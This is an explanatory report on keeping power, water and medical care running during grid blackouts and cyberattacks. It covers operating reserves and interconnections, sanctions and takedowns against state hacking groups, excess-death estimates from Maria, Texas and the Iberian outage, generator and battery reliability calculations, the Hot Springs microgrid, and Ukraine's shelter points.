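Stocks of spare equipment and foreign help have kept Ukraine's grid running through four years of strikes. They have not prevented long blackouts, including those in Kyiv in January and December 2026, because Russia can hit a substation again soon after crews repair it. A modest reserve might be enough for a country expecting a single attack, but in a long war stocks need constant resupply, and grid planning also has to cover air defence and concrete shelters around transformers.

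### Do reserves and neighbours help?

Operating reserves are the quickest protection, since they act within seconds to minutes. They are well suited to an attack that stops many small power stations. If 30 wind farms producing 20 megawatts each stopped together, the grid would lose 600 megawatts, less than the output of one large nuclear reactor.

Reserves only replace missing power, though. Before the Iberian blackout, Spain had enough reserves to cover the loss of two nuclear units, or 2,000 megawatts, according to EPRI (2025), an American electricity research institute. The grid collapsed anyway because the problem was excess voltage. The expert panel's simulations showed that more inertia wouldn't have prevented the collapse either. The panel instead recommended automatic control of the equipment that lowers voltage, so that operators no longer have to connect it by hand.

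Connecting to neighbours' grids lets countries share reserves. Ukraine's grid joined continental Europe's on 16 March 2022, three weeks after the invasion. It could join so quickly only because engineers had spent years preparing for a connection planned for 2023. Imports partly made up for bombed power stations, and the agreed limit on them rose to 1,700 megawatts in December 2023 and 2,100 a year later.

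The same lines can spread a failure. When a line disconnects, its power immediately shifts to other lines, including those in other countries, even if they lack the capacity to carry it. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes how a broken wire disconnected a 400,000-volt line. The grid was designed to survive that, but a couple of minutes later a power station unexpectedly cut its output, and other lines became increasingly overloaded.

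Portugal fared worse in the Iberian blackout that April. No generators there had disconnected before 12:33:18, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), yet within seconds the country lost power along with Spain. France was almost unaffected because automatic protection cut the lines at the Spanish border. To be safe, a connection between national grids therefore needs equipment that can cut it within a second or two.

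Direct-current links can also limit the spread because engineers can set how much power flows through them, but this only helps if the setting suits the emergency. During the collapse, Spain's direct-current link kept sending power to France at a constant rate and was the last connection to fail.

Spain's blackout also led to disagreement about how much interconnection is enough. Red Eléctrica stresses that the French link restarted its first substation within ten minutes. But Damian Cortinas, who chairs the board of ENTSO-E, said that doubling the link's capacity would neither have prevented the blackout nor sped up the recovery, according to The Sun's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*. They can both be right, because one live line is enough to begin a restart, and the pace after that depends largely on how quickly operators can rebuild their own network.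 A new link therefore helps most when a grid has no other live connection to a neighbour.

### Can governments deter or disrupt the attackers?

Deterrence is hard to measure because when it works, there is no attack to observe. Volt Typhoon spent years inside American networks without causing a known disruption, which is equally consistent with fear of retaliation and with a plan to wait for a war.

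Sanctions and criminal charges have a poor record against the military units that attack grids. The European Union sanctioned Sandworm's unit in July 2020, partly over the Ukrainian blackouts, and the United States charged six of the unit's officers that October, almost five years after the first blackout. The unit attacked Ukraine's grid twice more in 2022. Russia was then fighting a full-scale war, so these attacks are weak evidence about whether penalties would restrain it in peacetime, but they do suggest that planners should expect penalties to have no effect in the war scenario.

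Penalties came sooner for Iran but seem to have worked no better. In February 2024, less than three months after CyberAv3ngers began defacing industrial controllers, the US Treasury sanctioned six Iranian officials over the attacks. The group was still targeting energy companies in November 2026. An officer who never travels to the West and has no money there loses little from being sanctioned.

Taking away attackers' computers has a more visible effect, but it can be brief. In December 2023 the FBI removed malicious software from hundreds of American routers that Volt Typhoon used to disguise its connections. Within days, the network company Lumen saw the group trying to take over routers again. That attempt largely failed, but in November 2024 the security firm SecurityScorecard reported that the group was rebuilding. The FBI's operation gave utilities some months to look for intruders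 already inside their networks. It is too early to say how long the effects of the August 2026 operation against China-backed hackers will last.

Criminal groups may be easier to disrupt than military hacking units because criminals depend on one another's trust. After an international police operation seized the servers of the ransomware group LockBit in February 2024, the group had a new website within five days. But Britain's National Crime Agency said three months later that LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73 per cent, and that the number of criminals using its software had dropped from 194 to 69. Police had shown those criminals that many of them had been identified. A military hacking unit has no such customers to scare off, and its government can buy it new servers.

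## What can communities achieve?

In a blackout, a community can keep water, warmth and medical equipment available for some hours or days to the people most likely to die without them, although it cannot restart the grid or remove an intruder from a power company's network. Research on past blackouts suggests that simple measures for those people should come first, and that a generator is a poor safeguard unless someone maintains and refuels it.

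### What fails first?

| Time without power | What fails | What a community can prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Lifts, traffic lights, filling-station pumps, heating and cooling, then many medical devices | Spare batteries and a list of people who need them |
| Days | Phone networks, refrigerated food and medicine, tap water, generators that run out of fuel | Backup for water pumps, fuel deliveries, heated or cooled rooms |
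| Weeks | Hospitals, dialysis centres and sewage treatment, as machines break and supplies run short | Agreements to move patients elsewhere |

Eight hours is a useful dividing line because many batteries for home medical equipment last about that long, and a house can become dangerously hot or cold in that time. McBrien, Mork and colleagues (2026), in *The association between power outages and cardiovascular and respiratory hospitalizations*, studied outages of at least eight hours among 23 million older Americans. Emergency admissions for heart and circulatory disease were 2 per cent higher the day after an outage, and those for respiratory disease were 3 per cent higher on the day of the outage. The study counted a whole county as affected if 1 per cent of its customers lost power, so the effect on people who lost power is probably larger.

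Water supplies often fail after a power cut because pumps and treatment works need electricity. In Texas in February 2021, power cuts and burst pipes left 14 million people under notices to boil their water. Between Hurricane Maria and the end of 2017, the average household in Puerto Rico went 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without mobile phone coverage.

### How many people die in a long outage?

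No cyberattack caused the outages in Puerto Rico or Texas. Hurricane Maria destroyed Puerto Rico's grid. In Texas, extreme cold strained the supply, and operators cut off customers to prevent a total collapse. About 12 million people lost power over five days, according to *Changing sensitivity to cold weather in Texas power demand*.

Planners can still learn from these outages because an oxygen machine stops working when it loses power, whatever the cause. But floods, damaged houses and blocked roads also killed people, so an outage of the same length in mild weather would probably cause fewer deaths.

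Researchers usually estimate excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal conditions. The estimate includes people officials miss, such as a heart patient who died because an ambulance came late.

| Event | Deaths officials first or finally attributed to it | Estimated excess deaths | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria, household survey, to December 2017 | 64 | 4,645 | 793–8,498 |
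| Maria, death records, to February 2018 | 64 | 2,975 | 2,658–3,290 |
| Texas, one week in February 2021 | 246 | 702 | 426–978 |
| Spain, 28–30 April 2025 | 7 | 167 | 28–300 |

*Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018) reports the household survey. Researchers visited 3,299 randomly chosen homes and asked who had died. The range is wide because the families reported only 38 deaths after the hurricane. The families blamed about a third of these on delayed or interrupted medical care.

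*Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria* (Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues, 2018) used the island's death records instead, so its range is much narrower. But its estimate depends on how many people had left the island, because fewer residents means fewer expected deaths. The estimate falls from 2,975 to 1,191 if the departures are ignored. Many people did leave, so 2,975 is the better figure. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* (Cowan, Zavala and colleagues, 2025) cites a later review that put the toll at 3,000–3,500.

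BuzzFeed News (2021) projected expected deaths in Texas from the 2015–2019 pattern and removed deaths from COVID-19. KUT (2021) reported no spike in deaths in neighbouring states that had the storm but not the widespread outages. This suggests that the loss of power caused much of the harm, although the cold was also unusually severe for Texas. According to Insurance Journal (2022), 161 of the 246 deaths in the official count were from hypothermia and 25 were from existing illnesses made worse, for example by interrupted dialysis or oxygen treatment. Another 19 people died of carbon monoxide poisoning.

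Texan nursing homes offer a closer comparison, because only some lost power or water in the storm. In *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents*, Downer, Holland and colleagues (2025) found that weekly mortality in the homes that did was 0.13 percentage points higher than expected from the trend in the other homes, or roughly ten extra deaths a week among about 8,000 residents. In homes that lost both power and water, the difference was 0.6 points, though the range was 0.04 to 1.16. Homes that lost only one showed no clear difference. A nursing home that buys a generator should therefore also store water.

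The Iberian blackout of April 2025 is probably the best guide to a short outage caused by a cyberattack, because it lasted about ten hours, came without warning and left roads and houses intact. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) found 167 excess deaths in Spain by the end of the second day after the blackout, mostly among women aged 85 or older. It found no clear increase in Portugal, or in Spain over the whole week. Some of those who died may have been so frail they would have died within days anyway.

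### Will the generator last?

Most hospitals and many water plants rely on diesel generators. Marqusee and Stringer (2023), in *Distributed Energy Resource (DER) Reliability for Backup Electric Power Systems*, collected maintenance and failure records to measure how well such machines work. A generator has to be in working order when the grid fails, it has to start, and it has to keep running. The chance that it lasts *t* hours is the product of the three:

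chance = *A* × (1 − *F*) × e^(−*t*/*M*)

*A* is the chance that the generator is available, *F* the chance that it fails to start and *M* the average running time before a failure. For a well-maintained generator, *A* is 99.5 per cent, *F* about 1 per cent and *M* about 1,100 hours. For a poorly maintained one, *F* can be as high as 2 per cent and *M* as short as 50 hours. With *A* unchanged, the formula gives these results:

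| Length of outage | Well maintained | Poorly maintained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 96% | 60% |
| 3 days | 92% | 23% |
| 2 weeks | 73% | 0.1% |

An earlier analysis, *Reliability of emergency and standby diesel generators*, put the chance of a well-maintained generator running for two weeks at 80 per cent. One well-maintained generator is adequate for a day but risky for two weeks by either estimate, and a neglected one is risky even overnight.

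The formula assumes that nobody repairs the generator during the outage. This is sensible for planning because mechanics and parts may be hard to get when a whole region has no power. Marqusee and Stringer also note that some emergency repair contracts limit when staff have to respond, and a hospital can check its own contract for such limits in an afternoon.

A second generator helps a lot. If either could carry the whole load and their failures were independent, at least one would last two weeks about 92 per cent of the time. Sharing generators across a site also helps. If five buildings each relied on their own generator, with a 73 per cent chance of lasting that long, all five would keep their power only 20 per cent of the time. *Impact of Emergency Diesel Generator Reliability on Microgrids and Building-Tied Systems* found at most a 20 per cent chance of powering every building with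 separate generators, but at least a 93 per cent chance when the generators shared a network.

None of these figures allows for running out of fuel. A hypothetical generator that burns 100 litres an hour would empty a 10,000-litre tank in just over four days. By then, other hospitals, water plants and phone companies nearby would also be ordering diesel, and the depot may need electricity to pump it. After Superstorm Sandy in 2012, 89 per cent of hospitals in the disaster areas told the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) that they had faced substantial problems, including electrical failures and competition for fuel. At one New York hospital, flooding damaged the pumps that fed the generators, and staff had to evacuate 322 patients.

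Natural gas generators don't need fuel deliveries. NREL, a US government energy laboratory, estimated that they would last through 97.3 per cent of typical American outages, compared with 94.7 per cent for diesel generators. But a gas network can fail along with the grid if its equipment needs electricity, so a hospital planning for a regional blackout may still want diesel on site.

Water plants face the same problems with generators, but many have raised tanks that supply customers by gravity, which gives staff some hours to fix a generator that won't start. The plant needs enough backup power for treatment as well as pumping. Sewage pumps need their own backup supply, because without it sewage could overflow into the streets while the taps still run.

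### A microgrid after a hurricane

A microgrid is a local network with its own generation that can run when cut off from the main grid. Hot Springs, a mountain town of about 500 people in North Carolina, has one because a single line connects it to the rest of the grid. The utility, Duke Energy, installed 2 megawatts of solar panels and a battery that stores 4.4 megawatt-hours. The town usually draws less than 1 megawatt, so a full battery should last at least four hours, according to Renewable Energy World (2023).

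The microgrid began supplying the town centre on 2 October 2024, five days after Hurricane Helene, and ran for 143.5 hours (almost six days) until Duke restored the normal supply, according to WUNC's *In the wake of disasters, rural health could end up running on sunshine* (2025). It ran that long on a battery meant for four to six hours because the panels recharged the battery by day and Duke planned to limit the town's use at night.

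The microgrid ran for six days, but only after a five-day wait. Duke's crews needed permission to cross a damaged bridge before they could start work on the microgrid, according to a presentation published by Clean Energy Group (2025). A cyberattack would not have damaged the bridge, but the microgrid had also failed to take over automatically when a windstorm cut the town's power in April 2023, and staff had to start it by hand.

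The microgrid cost $14.5 million, WSOC-TV reported, or roughly $28,000 per resident. If the town centre had drawn a full megawatt throughout the Helene outage, the microgrid would have supplied 143,500 kilowatt-hours. At the $10 per kilowatt-hour used in earlier examples, that electricity would be worth about $1.4 million, so it would take about ten such outages to cover the cost. The true load was probably lower, in which case it would take more.

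The case for the microgrid is stronger because its battery can also serve the main grid on ordinary days, and because Duke Energy would otherwise have had to consider a second line through the mountains. SEPA (2025), an electricity industry group, says Duke found in its own comparison that the microgrid was cheaper than the alternatives, but that result applies to a remote town with one line. A suburb with several lines would probably get more from backup power at its clinic and water plant.

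### How long can a battery run a clinic?

The calculation is the battery's usable energy divided by the load. Suppose a clinic has a battery with 40 kilowatt-hours of usable energy and an essential load of 4 kilowatts:

- 0.4 kilowatts for vaccine and medicine fridges
- 0.8 for oxygen equipment
- 0.8 for lights, computers and phones
- 2.0 for heating

The battery lasts 40 ÷ 4 = 10 hours, enough for the Iberian blackout but not for a night and the following day. Staff could heat one room instead of the whole building (0.4 kilowatts) and switch off half the lights and computers (0.4). That halves the load to 2 kilowatts and doubles the time to 20 hours.

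Solar panels make cutting the load more valuable still. The last column assumes that they supply 24 kilowatt-hours a day and spreads that evenly over day and night:

| What stays on | Load | Battery alone | Battery and solar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything essential | 4 kW | 10 hours | 13 hours |
| One heated room, half the lights and computers | 2 kW | 20 hours | 40 hours |
| Fridges and oxygen only | 1.2 kW | 33 hours | About 8 days |

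At 1.2 kilowatts the clinic uses 28.8 kilowatt-hours a day. The panels supply 24 of these, so the battery has to supply only 4.8. At 1 kilowatt the clinic could run for as long as the sunny weather lasted. A few cloudy winter days would shorten all these times, and a clinic with no heating may have to close anyway. It helps to label the essential sockets and decide the order in which to switch equipment off beforehand, since the person on duty when the power fails may not know which switch controls the vaccine fridge.

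There is less evidence about the reliability of such batteries than of diesel generators. Marqusee and Stringer call their battery figures rough guidance because the industry had too little operating experience.

### Shared rooms and household supplies

Heating one public room takes far less energy than heating every home around it. Ukraine has set up public shelters across the country, called "Points of Invincibility", where people can get warm and charge their phones. Interfax-Ukraine's *More than 13,000 Invincibility Points prepared in Ukraine, another 2,500 require equipment* reported that the government wanted each to have a generator, fuel, heating and a satellite internet connection. About 2,500 still lacked some equipment.

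Kyiv alone has had 1,395 of these points, according to razomua.media's *1,395 Points of Invincibility in Kyiv*. More than 200,000 residents have used the 211 mobile ones, nearly 1,000 per point. *Ukrainians withstand days-long power cuts in crowded 'resilience' shelters* (Kovalenko, 2025) describes a mother near Kyiv who had been without power or heat for three days and spent much of the day in one of the points with her six-year-old son. That point was the size of a small shack and held about 20 people. If every point in Kyiv were that small, they would hold about 28,000 people, around 1 per cent of the city. Points in larger buildings hold more, but people use the network mainly to warm up, charge their phones and get help, and most people still sleep in cold flats.

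Nobody seems to have measured how many deaths shelter points prevent. They are likely to be least useful to the people at greatest risk, who may be unable to walk down ten flights of stairs when the lift has stopped. A shelter plan therefore needs volunteers who knock on doors, and transport for people who can't walk.

In hot weather, the shared room needs cooling instead. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* found that deaths in affected parts of the Tokyo area rose by about 11 per cent (range 2 to 22 per cent) in the first three days of an outage, though deaths there may already have been rising.

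Households can prepare for the first few days with stored water, food that needs no cooking, a battery radio and extra medicine. In the Puerto Rican survey, 14.4 per cent of households had difficulty getting medicine, the most common medical problem, and 9.5 per cent had trouble with breathing equipment that needs electricity. Households that rely on such equipment most need a spare battery and an agreed place to recharge it.

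Some preparations for a blackout can be deadly. Officials linked eight deaths to the Iberian blackout, and candles, fuel-burning heaters and generators accounted for four of them. Torches and battery-powered carbon monoxide alarms are cheap safeguards, and petrol generators are only safe outdoors, well away from windows.

### Who should get help first?

The months after Maria were deadliest in the poorest places. Santos-Burgoa and colleagues found 43 per cent more deaths than expected in the least developed municipalities. Cowan and colleagues found that areas where deaths from chronic disease were concentrated after the storm tended to have more older people, more apartment blocks and more households without a car. In Spain, Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear link between a region's income and its excess deaths. Whole regions may be too large to reveal one, but money may also matter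 more in a long outage, when people with savings can leave or buy a generator.

Communities that rely on households to prepare themselves will tend to protect the people who need it least. At an assumed $1,000 each, the price of the Hot Springs microgrid would buy 14,500 backup batteries for people who use medical devices at home. Those batteries can't replace every larger project, since they couldn't run a water plant, but they are a sensible first purchase for a town that knows who needs them. Keeping a list of those people current takes staff time every year, and the town should store it securely and keep a paper copy.

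### New equipment, new weaknesses

Much local backup equipment has a remote connection. Duke operates the Hot Springs microgrid remotely. CISA (2019) estimated that more than 2,000 American hospitals had connected their emergency power to remote monitoring, which warns staff when a generator develops a fault or runs low on fuel. These warnings are useful because neglected generators fail quickly, but an intruder who got into a supplier's system might reach many hospitals at once.

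Hospitals can keep most of the benefit of connecting backup equipment to the internet by putting a one-way gateway on the connection. The equipment should also start and run from a switch on site when the internet is disconnected. The only way to be sure it will is to unplug the connection during a test and run the hospital's real load for several hours, which also shows whether the generator is fit for use.

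### What communities cannot replace

Local equipment can't make up for the loss of large power stations. Between October 2025 and March 2026, Russia damaged more than 9,000 megawatts of Ukrainian generating capacity, according to the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026). Replacing that capacity would take 4,500 solar farms the size of the one at Hot Springs, and they would produce nothing at night. Aid groups had planned to help 1.7 million vulnerable people that winter, but UN Ukraine said the disruption far exceeded the scenarios in the plan. The humanitarian research group REACH (2026) found that local governments were also short of money and staff.

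A month after Hurricane Maria, only 9 of Puerto Rico's 68 hospitals had their power back, according to *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure*. Dialysis centres appear to have lacked generator fuel, clean water and working phones, and some had to bring in generators and water filters from the mainland. In an outage lasting weeks, moving dialysis patients to a region with power may be safer than keeping a struggling centre open. A town has to arrange the beds and transport beforehand, because its phones may not work during the outage.
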